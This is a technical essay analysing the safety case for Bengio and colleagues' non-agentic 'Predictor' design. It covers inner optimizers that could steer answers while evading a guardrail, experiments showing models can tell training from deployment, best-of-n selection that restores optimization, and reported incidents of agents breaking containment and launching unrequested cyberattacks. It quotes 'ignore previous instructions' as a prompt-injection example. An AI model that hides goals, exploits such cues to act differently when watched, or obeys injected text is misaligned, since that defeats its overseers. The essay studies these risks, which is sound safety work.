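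As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. "Plausible" is defined as in the second of the 2024 bounds on harm, with the same cutoff α. Suppose one plausible model gives a 50% chance each to a person choosing X or Y, and another gives 50% each to X or Z. The pessimistic imitator then chooses X half the time, never chooses Y or Z, and asks a human for help the other half. If the true model is among the plausible ones, an AI that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the real person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a practical version, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

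### Random networks as the base

Bengio and colleagues do not mention quantilizers in their 2026 design, but its main safety theorem has the same form as Taylor's guarantee. They even call the distribution of randomly initialized networks the "base distribution".

| | Quantilizer | 2026 safety theorem |
|---|---|---|
| What the process selects | An action | A Predictor |
| Base distribution | Trusted actions | Randomly initialized networks with similar loss |
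| Risk under the base | Expected cost | R_shell, the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any loss band |
| Largest increase | 1/q | C_bad |

The main difference is in the last row. Designers choose a quantilizer's q but cannot directly set C_bad, which is a property of the training process. The limit set by q also holds for every possible harm, while C_bad covers only the harm in question.

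Sorting networks by loss matters because the overall probability ratio between trained and random networks is astronomically large, as the ratio between a posterior and its prior can be. Among networks with similar loss, training may change the proportions of different kinds of network much less.

The same method gives a bound for theories. If we sort theories into groups with equal likelihood, Bayes' rule multiplies every prior in a group by the same factor, so hostile theories make up the same share of the group before and after the data arrive. Their share of the whole posterior therefore can't exceed their largest share in any one group. The bound matches the 2026 theorem with C_bad equal to 1, and it holds for any amount of data if the system samples exactly from the posterior.

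Suppose theories that fit the data well have 1% of the prior probability, and one-thousandth of that belongs to hostile theories, which is one part in 100,000 of the total. Once the data have ruled out all the theories that fit badly, the hostile theories' share will have grown a hundredfold, to one part in 1,000. It can grow no further unless they start to fit the data better than the other remaining theories.

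The safety of sampling therefore depends on the share of hostile theories among those that fit the data best. The 2026 claim about neutrality concerns their share of all models, which could be tiny even if they make up a large share of the best-fitting ones. Most honest theories fit badly because they describe some other world. Xu's beings would deliberately match the data, so their theories would be concentrated among the best-fitting ones.

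## Whether gradient descent can train goals into a posterior sampler

Training could introduce goals even if the posterior contained no hostile theories. Nobody can compute the exact posterior, so engineers would train a neural network to approximate it. They would use gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. This puts direct pressure on the network's answers but only indirect pressure on how it computes them. The exact posterior is a formula and has no goals, but a network that agrees with it on almost every query could still contain a process that pursues one.

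### Optimizers inside a network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors warned that if looking ahead helps with a task, training may produce a network that runs its own search whenever someone uses it. Such a search, called an inner optimizer, needs a standard for ranking its options. Training tests that standard only on the training queries, so the standard may favor unintended options in new situations.

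Search can help a network sample theories. In the tree of four theories, the network should take the branch to A and B 14 times in 20, and it can memorize that figure. In a tree with more theories than anyone could list, it has to estimate how well the theories down each branch would score before it has built any of them. Searching ahead is one way to do this, and it is harmless if the search ranks unfinished theories by their fit to the data. The worry is about a search that ranks answers by the effects they would have.

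The Predictor would probably also need some ability to plan. Forecasting a swindler's next step requires working out roughly which step would serve the swindler. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI "scheming", distinguishes the capability for such behavior from the propensity, since a model may scheme when instructed to but show no tendency to do so otherwise. An accurate Predictor would have much of the capability, so the dispute is over whether training could give it the propensity too.

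### Reinforcement learning inside a computer

Training a GFlowNet resembles reinforcement learning in practice as well as in its mathematics. The network learns largely from objects it has built itself, and each object is scored only when it is complete. The loss then assigns credit to all the choices that built the object. If the network produces theory A too rarely, one update raises the probability of both choices that lead to A, including the first, which the network made before the object was scored. Reinforcement learning teaches agents to plan in much the same way, by crediting early actions for later results.

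In the 2025 design, even the scoring of theories depends partly on the world model that generates them. Its theories supply synthetic data for training the inference machine, which estimates the likelihoods used to score theories. A theory could therefore affect the scores of later theories. If each update treats the other network as fixed, nothing in the loss favors generating theories that change how the inference machine scores. An update that credited the world model for later scores would favor this.

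Bengio and colleagues distinguish their method from reinforcement learning, in which an agent changes the world to increase its reward. Their training process changes only the network's parameters. The data stay fixed, and nothing that happens outside the computer affects the loss. By contrast, a forecaster rewarded for long-term accuracy could do well by making the world more predictable.

Isolation from the world does not by itself prevent a system from learning goals. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, became superhuman with the help of simulated games, and it still played to win against people. It had learned in isolation to bring about an outcome because its training rewarded winning. The distinction therefore depends on the score for theories not including any such outcome, and the fixed data matter because they keep such outcomes out of the score.

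Bengio and colleagues also ask whether their system could behave like an agent trained by reinforcement learning in a simulated environment, with the same risk of reward tampering. They reply that it has no explicit reward signal, keeps many hypotheses instead of settling on one policy, and answers all kinds of questions, not only those about how to reach a goal. But a GFlowNet does train on a score for each theory, so the system lacks a reward only in the sense that the score doesn't depend on an outcome in the world. The other two differences make the training less like that of an agent, but they don't prevent a network from using an internal search to find its answers.

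### Queries without memory

The 2025 design also starts a fresh instance of the system for each query, with no memory of earlier ones, and identical queries get identical answers. An agent usually carries its goals and its understanding of its situation from one moment to the next, but this system has nowhere to store them between queries.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent could still infer its situation from the wording of a query. They suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the query, or stipulating that the AI has no contact with the world. Neither is possible for the 2026 Guardrail, because its central question is what would happen if the system released a particular answer. The context of that question may also include earlier queries, which help in judging accumulated risk but restore some of the continuity that the ban on memory removes.

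Steering doesn't necessarily require memory. A Predictor could steer the random walk toward +10 with one fixed rule, because each query includes the marker's position. A lack of memory hinders plans whose steps depend on what happened earlier, but it doesn't prevent a consistent bias.

### How much training could favor dangerous networks

The 2026 design addresses the worry about inner optimizers with a safety theorem, which bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by R_shell times C_bad. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss band before training, and C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share. The theorem requires only that C_bad be finite, so even a training process that always produced a dangerous network could satisfy it. For example, if one network in a billion were dangerous in every band before training, C_bad for that process would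 be a billion and the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

No part of the loss measures whether a network is dangerous, so Bengio and colleagues reason that training could favor dangerous networks only through properties it responds to, such as capability, coherence and fit to the data. Gradient descent would concentrate on a tiny group of dangerous networks only if the training signal happened to contain information about where that group lies.

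An appendix gives this a mathematical form. Let φ be a particular value of the features that training can respond to, which include the size of the gradients, the remaining errors and the curvature of the loss. Within one loss band, define

K = ln [ max over φ of P(dangerous | φ) / P(dangerous) ]

If training changes the mix of networks in a band only through these features, it can multiply the dangerous share by at most e^K. Suppose one network in a billion is dangerous, one in a thousand has an unusual pattern of curvature, and every dangerous network has that pattern. Then one in a million networks with the pattern is dangerous. Training that strongly favored the pattern could raise the dangerous share 1,000-fold, so K is ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

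Bengio and colleagues expect K to grow no faster than in proportion to m, the number of independent errors that the harm requires. That could still make C_bad, which nobody has measured, enormous. In the example of the mental-health chatbot, m is 10,000, and if K were equal to m, training could multiply the dangerous share by up to e^10,000, or about 10^4,343. The bound would still be reassuring if the dangerous share started at 10^−20,000, the figure that assumes independent errors, but not if it started at 10^−850, as in the geometric example, which also has 10,000 relevant dimensions. If K were a tenth of m, the bound in the geometric example would be about 10^−416, which is reassuring.

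A larger network, with more dimensions, makes harm less likely only if the harm keeps requiring a fixed share of the squared error to lie in the relevant dimensions while the average share there shrinks. In the geometric example, the harm requires 2%, which is twice the average share. If it always required twice the average share, the chance of harm would stay near 10^−840 by the appendix's formula, however many dimensions there were.

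### Capability and errors with one cause

Training for low loss selects capable networks, and capable networks may be better at planning. The loss bands address part of this objection, because a network that becomes a better predictor during training moves to another band, which does not by itself raise C_bad. But R_shell must then be small in the lowest-loss bands, where the capable networks are.

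Suppose engineers abandoned gradient descent and drew random parameters until they found a network with a very low loss. This would take far too much computing to be practical, but C_bad would be exactly 1 because no training had taken place. The network could still be a planner if most networks with a loss that low achieve it by planning. So a capable predictor could be a planner even if nothing in the training process favored dangerous networks.

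A planner is dangerous only if its planning shapes the released answers toward harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is rare because harm would require a long, consistent pattern of underestimated risks, whether the errors came from an inner optimizer, ordinary approximation error or an exaggerated belief in a hidden villain. Few of the possible patterns of error meet that requirement.

But a single flaw can cause many errors at once, as in the chatbot example. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a study of how language models become sycophantic, gives a real example. When asked for moral verdicts on people's posts, the models that had been through only the first stage of training gave almost the same label whatever the post said. Their errors were correlated, though no goal is needed to explain this. An inner optimizer would be another single cause of correlated errors, and it could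 direct them toward a goal.

The appendix includes a term for how far random networks depart from an even spread over patterns. Bengio and colleagues point out that this departure can help, because a network whose initial estimates are near 50% is far from the very low estimates of harm that would get past the Guardrail. This helps at the start of training, but a finished Predictor has to give low estimates constantly because most actions are safe.

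They also concede that an inner optimizer could remain in the weights, giving coherent explanations while it steers the answers that matter for safety. They argue that it would have to either reveal itself in the Explainer's statements or make consistent errors, which they describe as high-loss behavior. But the increase in loss could be very small. If a Predictor answers 1% where the posterior is 10%, on one training query in a million, each such answer adds about 0.14 nats of KL divergence, and the average loss rises by only 0.00000014 nats.

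To prevent this dilution, the design requires the training objective to give questions about harm a guaranteed share of the weight. If that share were 1% and a tenth of those answers were wrong in the same way, the average loss would rise by about 0.00014, a thousand times as much. That makes a broad bias easier for training to correct, but a bias confined to a few unprecedented situations would still add very little to the loss.

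### Training on outcomes and over long periods

Agency is a matter of degree, and so is the pressure that training puts on a system to become an agent. That pressure plausibly grows when the training signal depends more on outcomes, when those outcomes take longer to arrive, and when the system acts and gets feedback more often. It also grows when more has to happen in the world between the system's output and the rewarded result. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price, acting many times a second, would almost certainly be a powerful agent if it worked at all. Reinforcement learning on today's language models creates less of this pressure, because the tasks are shorter and involve less interaction with the world.

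A Predictor trained on a fixed dataset would be near the bottom of this scale, since the loss scores each answer directly. A GFlowNet that builds theories would be somewhat higher, because a theory may take thousands of steps to build and training credits every step for the finished result. Its score still does not depend on events in the world. In the 2026 design, the Explainer could learn this way, and its statements affect averaged answers along with the Predictor's probabilities.

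Even methods near the bottom of the scale call for caution, for two reasons. First, a network could learn to imitate a system from the top, for example by predicting a powerful agent's outputs, and so acquire its behavior without receiving a reward. Second, agency may make a system more capable for the same amount of computing. If so, a less agentic method would need more computing to match it, which could bring back some of the planning the method was supposed to avoid. Nobody knows how large this effect is. It is a reason to doubt that the risk is zero, but not to think that all training methods are equally risky.

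### Evidence from language models

LawZero has not published a test of whether a trained Predictor has goals, so the nearest evidence comes from language models, which are first trained only to predict text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured several kinds of sycophancy at successive stages of training in SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often the model's answers to open-ended questions validated the user and how often they accepted the user's framing of the problem.

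| Stage of training | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, after predicting text | 36.9% | 90.7% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| After training on preferences | 75.6% | 94.7% |
| Finished model | 74.2% | 95.2% |

The figures for the base model are the least reliable, because the researchers could keep only about a third of its answers. Still, the rate of validation was highest after fine-tuning on example answers, a stage that also trains the network to predict text and differs from pretraining mainly in what the network imitates. Training on preferences, the stage people usually blame for flattery, slightly lowered the rate.

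These results suggest that removing rewards from training would not be enough to keep unwanted human habits out of a Predictor, though sycophancy isn't a goal and the results don't show that the base model had one. Keeping those habits out would depend largely on contextualization, which is supposed to make the network explain what people write instead of continuing it. LawZero cites a related Anthropic finding that models trained on text mentioning undesirable behavior become more likely to behave that way.

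Reports of more serious misbehavior are harder to interpret. In his September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio discusses incidents in which AI agents broke out of containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He attributes such behavior both to trial-and-error training, which makes systems seek goals, and to imitating people who were pursuing their own goals. But these agents went through both kinds of training, so the incidents can't show what prediction alone would produce.

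Good behavior is also weak evidence of good goals. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), it becomes less informative as systems grow more capable, because a system with the wrong goals may find it useful to behave well. The paper also describes the evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. The incidents that Bengio discusses came later and are more serious, but it is still unclear what role each kind of training played in them.

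Looking for goals inside a network requires deciding what counts as a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioral and internal tests for goals both rest on contestable assumptions. It describes work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a network's activations (the numbers that pass through it as it runs) whether it had learned from sparse or dense feedback. They took sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. By that standard, a GFlowNet scored only on finished theories might count as goal-directed and a Predictor scored on every answer might not, regardless of what either would do to the world.

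A LawZero experiment bears on whether a network could tell training from deployment. The researchers disturbed the activations of language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models processed one sentence in a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. They either set some activations to zero, a technique called dropout that developers have used in training, or added random noise, as developers sometimes do when a model is in use. LawZero reports that all the models could easily find the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

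The models could also learn from examples in the prompt to tell dropout from noise. Qwen3-32B could do so to some extent without examples, and did better as the disturbance grew stronger. Its accuracy fell when the researchers gave it examples with the labels swapped, which suggests that it already associated each disturbance with the right name. A network might therefore recognize training from a signal that is not in the text, and removing references to the AI from its queries would not hide that signal. Developers could avoid this particular clue by treating activations the same way in training and in use. The experiment shows a capability that a deceptive inner optimizer could exploit, but it does not show that any of the models contained such an optimizer.

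### Tests that can refute but not certify

Bengio and colleagues propose searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, using adversarial testing and sampling methods from statistical physics. Such a search can show that R_shell is not low, but it cannot prove that R_shell is low. For C_bad, they suggest comparing networks with the same loss and checking whether gradients, curvature or the other features that training responds to can be used to predict which networks belong to a stand-in for the dangerous group. Accurate predictions would be a sign that K is large.

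A failure to predict would be harder to interpret because it would apply only to the features the researchers had measured. They would also first need dangerous networks to study. If such networks are as rare as the theory requires, researchers would have to build them deliberately, and the ones they built might not resemble the ones that training would produce.

Repeating the whole training process would test C_bad and R_shell together. If 1,000 independent runs produced no dangerous Predictor, researchers could say with 95% confidence that the chance of producing one was below about 0.3% per run. That bound is far weaker than one in a million, and nobody could afford 1,000 training runs of a very large network. Researchers would also need a reliable way to recognize a dangerous Predictor, but its definition refers to a posterior that nobody can compute.

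Small artificial worlds avoid both problems, because training takes little compute and the correct probabilities are known. Bengio and colleagues already suggest creating simple cases of self-fulfilling prediction to teach the Predictor what effects its answers can have. Researchers could train thousands of small Predictors on the random walk and measure whether their forecasts push the marker toward particular places. They could also compare networks trained from scratch with networks that start as language models. If only the networks that started as language models steered the marker, imitation would be the likely cause. If the networks trained from scratch also steered it, gradient descent would have produced the behavior without any reward for it.

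## How selecting among samples brings optimization back

A sampler that draws each answer with exactly the right probability and has no hidden goals can still become part of a strong optimizer if someone just draws many samples and keeps the best one. The search then happens outside the network, either in a few lines of code or when a researcher picks from a list.

### Keeping the best of n draws

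Best-of-n selection means drawing n samples and keeping the one that scores highest. Developers often use it to improve a language model's answers, with a second model scoring them. If a system drew eight theories from the earlier example and kept the one with the highest reward, it would return A unless all eight draws missed it. Each draw misses A 60% of the time, so the chance of returning A is 1 − 0.6^8, or 98.3%.

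Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the probability of returning any outcome x when no two outcomes have the same score:

P(best of n is x) = F(x)^n − F⁻(x)^n

F(x) is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than x, and F⁻(x) is the chance that it scores lower than x. Subtracting F⁻(x)^n removes the cases where every draw scores lower than x.

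| Theory | Single draw | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 98.3% |
| B | 30% | 1.7% |
| C | 20% | 0.007% |
| D | 10% | 0.000001% |

Averaging over theories selected this way gives a 1.003% chance of harm instead of 19.7%. Getting the same effect on A's share by raising the inverse temperature would require a β of about 14.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of the selected results from the original distribution is

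log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 8 this is 2.08 − 0.875, or about 1.2 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The derivation replaces each draw's score with its rank u, the share of the distribution that scores lower. A single draw's rank is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n ranks has density n × u^(n−1), so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) × log u under that density. The average of log u for the highest rank is −1/n, which gives the formula.

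This formula is exact if scores vary continuously, so that draws never repeat or tie. Many papers also treated it as exact for language models, but Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. If the samples are tosses of a fair coin and heads scores higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many tosses there are. In the four-theory example, the true divergence is 0.84 nats, compared with 1.2 from the formula, because eight draws from four theories must repeat some of them.

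If no outcome has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With eight draws and a δ of one in a million, the error is at most about 0.0001 nats. The formula should therefore be very accurate for long theories or detailed plans, because the same one is rarely drawn twice.

Best-of-n selection can multiply an outcome's probability by at most n, because an outcome can be selected only if at least one of the n draws produces it. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds a family of divergences between the selected and original distributions, the strictest of which gives the same factor. If a disaster has a one-in-a-million chance on each draw, keeping the best of eight raises that to at most eight in a million. This limit matches a quantilizer's guarantee with q = 1/n, and it likewise keeps disasters unlikely only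 if they are unlikely enough in the original distribution.

The limit grows quickly if the selected samples are used to train the sampler for the next round. Llama 2's developers, for example, fine-tuned the model on best-of-n results. If the sampler learned to reproduce each round's selected samples, ten rounds of best-of-eight could multiply an outcome's probability by up to 8^10, or about a billion.

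### Where the designs leave room for selection

Bengio's 2025 and 2026 designs include or anticipate four situations in which a user, or something else outside the Predictor, favors some of its outputs over others.

| Situation | What gets a score | Source of the score | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing experiments | An experiment | A network that estimates information gain | The result should help tell the theories apart |
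| Asking for a plan | A complete plan | The user's goal and the system's forecasts | The plan is likely to achieve the goal |
| Asking what an agent would do | The next action | The goals of the agent in the question | The action would serve that agent |
| Choosing a self-fulfilling prediction | A possible answer | Written rules in the Scaffold | Depends on the rule, for example less predicted harm |

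Plans and agents' actions are scored on what happens in the world. An experiment is scored on the system's uncertainty, but running it still changes the world. The designers' rules determine whether the score for a self-fulfilling prediction concerns the world.

### Experiments with side effects

In the 2025 design, the experiment generator learns entirely from simulated results. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment, and the system draws a relevant theory from the posterior and simulates an outcome as though that theory were true. A second network learns from many such examples to estimate information gain, and its estimates become the reward for training the generator. Bengio and colleagues chose this method to avoid working through many combinations of theories and outcomes for every experiment.

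The generator therefore gets no reward for what happens in a laboratory, but its score leaves out the side effects of an experiment. In the four-theory example, one way to learn which theory is true is to carry out the risky action and see whether harm follows. The expected information gain is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true theory were known:

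0.496 − 0.210 = 0.286 nats

Suppose the alternative is a harmless laboratory test for the dangerous mechanism in C and D, and the test gives the wrong answer a quarter of the time. Its information gain is 0.111 nats. A generator that sampled the risky action and this test in proportion to their information gain would propose the risky action 72% of the time. If a laboratory requested eight proposals and ran the most informative one, it would choose the risky action more than 99.99% of the time.

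A guardrail with a 5% limit would block this experiment because the predicted chance of harm is 19.7%. The protection comes from the forecast, since random sampling would still propose the experiment most of the time. People also have to carry out or simulate the experiment, which gives them another chance to reject it.

### Plans and imagined agents

Asking for a plan that would achieve a goal amounts to sampling from the plans that succeed. By Bayes' rule,

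P(plan | success) = P(plan) × P(success | plan) / P(success)

Suppose one in a thousand of the plans the system might produce is ruthless, and ruthless plans work 90% of the time. If ordinary plans work 10% of the time, ruthless ones make up 0.9% of the plans sampled conditional on success. If the goal is so hard that ordinary plans work only one time in a million, ruthless ones make up 99.9%. The sampler has a β of 1 in both cases and never compares two plans. This helps explain why Bengio and colleagues worry that sampling likely plans could resemble reward maximization.

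A related worry arises when a goal is hard to achieve without breaking a safety rule. Most plans that appear to achieve the goal and follow the rule may rely on an unintended reading of the rule. One proposed response is for the guardrail to reject any question whose premise is very improbable, especially if harm could result.

That rule also limits how much a request can raise the probability of extreme plans. Since P(success | plan) is at most 1, conditioning on success multiplies a plan's probability by at most 1/P(success). If the system rejected premises with a probability below 1%, the factor could not exceed 100. In the example with the very hard goal, the overall chance of success is about 0.09%, so the system would refuse the request. A user who kept the best of eight permitted plans could raise the limit to 800. The limit depends on the system estimating the chance of success correctly.

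When a question asks what an agent would do next, one sample may be enough to bring optimization back, because the imagined agent has already selected among its options. If someone asks what a chess grandmaster would play, a single accurate answer is usually a strong move. A more accurate Predictor therefore plays better chess, even though it has no preference about who wins.

Bengio and colleagues foresee that someone could, even by accident, build a program that repeatedly sends the Predictor such questions and carries out the answers. The Predictor's lack of memory doesn't prevent this, because the program can store everything it needs.

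As a defense, they propose a guardrail that checks both questions and answers and is at least as capable as the AI it guards. They add that technical measures alone cannot prevent such misuse, and also call for laws and international agreements.

### Predictions that make themselves true

A released forecast can affect the event it describes. The 2026 design therefore looks for an answer q that the Predictor would still give after taking its release into account:

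q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The term do(release q) means that the system sets the released answer to q, and the Predictor must forecast the effects of this action. An answer that satisfies the equation is a fixed point.

Suppose savers leave their money in a bank if the published chance of failure is below 30%, and withdraw it otherwise. If they leave it, the bank has a 2% chance of failing. If they withdraw it, the chance rises to 95%. Both 2% and 95% are fixed points, so either forecast would be accurate if published. The choice of which one to publish largely determines whether the bank survives.

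Bengio and colleagues assign this choice to the Scaffold, which must use explicit, audited criteria. One acceptable criterion is to prefer the answer that more closely satisfies the equation, but both answers satisfy it exactly. Another is to prefer the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm, which selects 2% if bank failure is the harmful event. The Guardrail offers further protection. If the bank would have a 5% chance of failing without a forecast, releasing 95% would raise the log-odds of failure by about 5.9, far above a threshold such as 0.1.

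Some questions have no fixed point. Suppose that forecasting at least a 50% chance of crowds at a beach keeps people away, making the true chance 20%. A lower forecast attracts people and makes it 80%. No forecast can be correct once people read it. The Scaffold can then release the answer that comes closest to satisfying the equation, which here is 50%, still 30 percentage points off.

Choosing between two answers to one question is a very limited search, but repeated choices can add up. In the earlier random walk, every prediction from 25% to 75% is a fixed point at every step. A Scaffold that always released 75% would move the marker from 0 to +10 in 20 steps on average. The Predictor could satisfy consequence invariance throughout, because the steering would come entirely from the Scaffold's rule for choosing answers.

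### Accurate forecasts in the service of a goal

None of this requires the Predictor to lie or make mistakes. Critics of the 2025 design have argued online that its distinction between agents and non-agents is therefore too sharp. A network that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as a program plays the highest-rated move. Similarly, someone could ask an honest system what code to put in a robot and install whatever it suggested. Accurate predictions would then guide the robot's behavior, even if the network had no hidden goal.

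The objection shows that a non-agentic component doesn't guarantee a non-agentic system, but not that using an honest predictor is as dangerous as using an agent. A predictor that aims only at truth gives the same answer whatever people intend to do with it, unless the answer changes the outcome, whereas a capable agent may choose its answer to get around their precautions. If a predictor produces a bad plan, people can discard it without the predictor trying to stop them.

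That advantage shrinks when a program queries the AI again after every setback, because each new query describes the latest obstacle and each answer helps the program get past it. The combined system can then respond to resistance much as an agent does, so a single plan that people read and can reject is less worrying than an automatic loop.

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, compares the Predictor to a weather model, which has no preference about the weather. If a program ran the model on a thousand cloud-seeding plans and carried out the one predicted to bring a particular farm the most rain, the combined system would be optimizing for rain on that farm.

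In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent. They separate the part that acts from the part that must stay honest, and they want any goals to appear in the Scaffold's code or in human decisions, where people can inspect them. They also restrict the use of tools such as databases and simulations:

- A tool call must help the Predictor answer the current question more accurately.
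- Its result may enter the Predictor only as information, after contextualization if it is a new document.
- If a network learns to choose tools, its measure of success must be the Predictor's accuracy and not an effect on the world.

These rules would exclude a tool-choosing network trained to make money, for instance, but they cover only information gathering.

### How far an audit limits the search

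An audit can establish what a program selects for, which is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights. For example, auditors would notice a rule that selected whichever forecast made the developer the most money. But approving a rule does not limit how many candidates the program searches, and the same rule shifts the results by about 1.2 nats with eight candidates and 12.8 nats with a million.

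Suppose a system chooses whichever plan looks most useful among those the Guardrail approves. One candidate in 100 is harmful, and the harmful plans look more useful than the rest because they ignore harm to other people. The Guardrail mistakenly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, so a single random candidate has a one in 100,000 chance of being both harmful and approved. With eight candidates, the chance of choosing an approved harmful plan is at most eight in 100,000. If the number of candidates rises to a million and nothing else changes, the Guardrail approves ten harmful plans on average, and the system almost certainly chooses one of them.

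A similar problem occurs in language models. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that drawing more answers worsens over-optimization of an imperfect score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) relates this to the winner's curse, in which the top-scoring candidate often owes part of its score to an error in its favor. As selection becomes stronger, true quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The paper defines a threshold beyond which more selection changes the output without improving it.

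Developers could stop near that threshold if they could measure true quality. They can measure it for mathematical problems with known answers, but not for plans whose worst effects would be unprecedented.

An audit of the Scaffold has another limitation. Auditors can easily read the rule "prefer the answer with less predicted harm", but the predicted harm comes from a neural network and depends on the designers' definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve alignment by itself. They argue that theirs can be imperfect because it affects only the Guardrail and their analysis of the system.

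That argument is reasonable if the Guardrail only checks answers that nobody has selected for passing. It is weaker if the Scaffold compares candidates by predicted harm, or if an outer program searches for the most useful plan that passes. Both put pressure on the definition that it may not withstand. The pressure is slight when choosing between two forecasts about a bank, but much greater when searching a million plans.

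Auditors would therefore need to approve the selection criterion and also limit the number of candidates, the number of consecutive decisions and the use of results in later rounds. The 2026 requirement for audited selection covers the criteria but sets no limit on the number of candidates. If a program chose among eight samples at each of three steps, it could multiply the probability of any sequence of actions by at most 8^3, or 512. Over 40 steps the maximum would be about 10^36, which is so large that it would rule out almost nothing.

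## What each part of the safety case carries

The code around the Predictor limits selection. The case for trusting the Predictor itself has three parts. The Predictor covers many theories, by sampling them or averaging over them. It is trained to model the truth about a fixed set of data, in which contextualization separates claims from facts. It has no goals, because its training never rewards the effects of its answers.

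The table compares variants of the design with ingredients removed, to show what each ingredient contributes. "Reduced" means a variant has a safeguard against the danger, not that the danger is gone, and "exposed" means it has no safeguard. The entries are original inferences from how developers would train each variant, not findings from the literature or experiments.

| Variant | Overconfidence | Steering the world through answers | Imitation of human goals | Agents built on top |
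|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 2026 design | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Partly reduced |
| No stake in outcomes, but keeps only its best theory | Exposed | Reduced | Reduced, with less margin | Guardrail unreliable |
| Samples plans in proportion to their real-world results | Exposed | Exposed | Depends on the training data | Already close to an agent |
| Aims at the posterior, but developers choose versions by results after deployment | Mostly reduced | Exposed | Reduced, unless approval counts as a result | Guardrail less trustworthy |

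The full design has a different safeguard in each column. The posterior target keeps theories C and D in the calculation, consequence-invariant training removes the reward for steering, and contextualization keeps the network from imitating people who write with goals. Contextualization should also help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI will read. If a web page contained the words "ignore previous instructions", the system would record that the words appeared there and would have no reason to obey them. Bengio and colleagues expect only partial protection, because an attacker might corrupt the program that contextualizes the text.

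The safeguards are weakest against agents built on top of the system. The Guardrail can reject harmful answers, but the safety theorem doesn't cover those agents. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might need just two restrictions. Users could ask only about facts, and they could not ask how an agent would behave. The second rule would block a question about what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. But a program could still submit questions about whether each of a thousand procedures would produce the drug, without mentioning a chemist, so the system would also have to filter questions by their likely harm, as Fornasiere and colleagues propose.

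### Keeping only the best theory

Suppose a system trains on contextualized data and gets no feedback from consequences, but keeps only the most probable theory. In the four-theory example, it keeps only A and is overconfident.

Such a system still has no more reason to steer the world than the full design has. The proof that the posterior is consequence-invariant also works here. The 2026 definition counts the theories themselves as part of the past, so a consequence shuffle σ leaves A unchanged, just as it leaves the data D unchanged. Since a shuffle also preserves prior probabilities,

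P₀(σy | σx, A, D) = P₀(y | x, A, D)

The best-theory system therefore meets the same condition as the posterior. Bengio and colleagues think that some other non-Bayesian methods probably do too.

Ties are an exception, because a hidden preference could settle the choice between two equally probable theories. A fixed tie-breaking rule would prevent this.

Dropping theories does more damage to the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare. That argument concerns harms that require many errors in the same direction, and discarding one theory can cause all of those errors. Suppose that withholding an answer leaves a 1% chance of harm under every theory, while releasing it leads to the chances in the four-theory example. Releasing the answer then raises the log-odds of harm by about 3.2 under the posterior but not at all under A. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 would withhold the answer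 if it used the posterior and release it if it used only A. The guardrail using only A would repeat this mistake on every query that depends on the danger in C and D, even without a hidden goal to coordinate the errors.

Bengio and colleagues rely on coverage, meaning that when the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, they expect the posterior to represent that uncertainty and the Guardrail to act on it. If the training target ignored the mechanism, even a perfectly trained Predictor would fail to prevent the harm.

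Coverage also provides some protection if contextualization partly fails. Suppose the training data fit two readings of the phrase "this product is safe". On the literal reading, the product has a 40% chance of being dangerous. On the other, the phrase means only that knowledgeable people would call the product safe, and there is a 1% chance that they wouldn't. If the second reading is the more probable, at 70%, a best-theory system adopts it and answers 1%. It has gone back to imitating people. Averaging over both readings gives

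0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 40% = 12.7%

Bengio and colleagues require what they call semantic coverage, meaning that the Predictor must not confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning unless the data justify it. This is part of their response to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report what it has worked out instead of what people would say. They consider the problem only partly solved, because a network might hold information that never appears in the Explainer's statements.

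### Scoring plans by their results

Developers must score a sampler some other way if its target is no longer the truth. If they score plans by how well they turn out in the world, the sampler also acquires a goal, so this variant loses both the truth target and the absence of goals that the safety case relies on.

The sampler still produces varied plans, but they can all depend on the same false belief about the world. It can therefore be as overconfident as a maximizer, even though its varied plans make it look uncertain.

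Rewarding a system for the results of its plans also gives it an incentive to mislead. Suppose a plan produces reward only if people carry it out. They do so 20% of the time after reading an accurate description and 60% of the time after reading a misleading one, so the misleading description gets three times the average reward. A sampler that chose between the two in proportion to average reward would choose the misleading one 75% of the time.

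This system might imitate human goals if its developers start with a language model, which might already have picked up such goals from text. A network trained from scratch has no human goals to imitate, but the reward still gives it a goal. If anything carries out the system's plans automatically, the system is already an agent.

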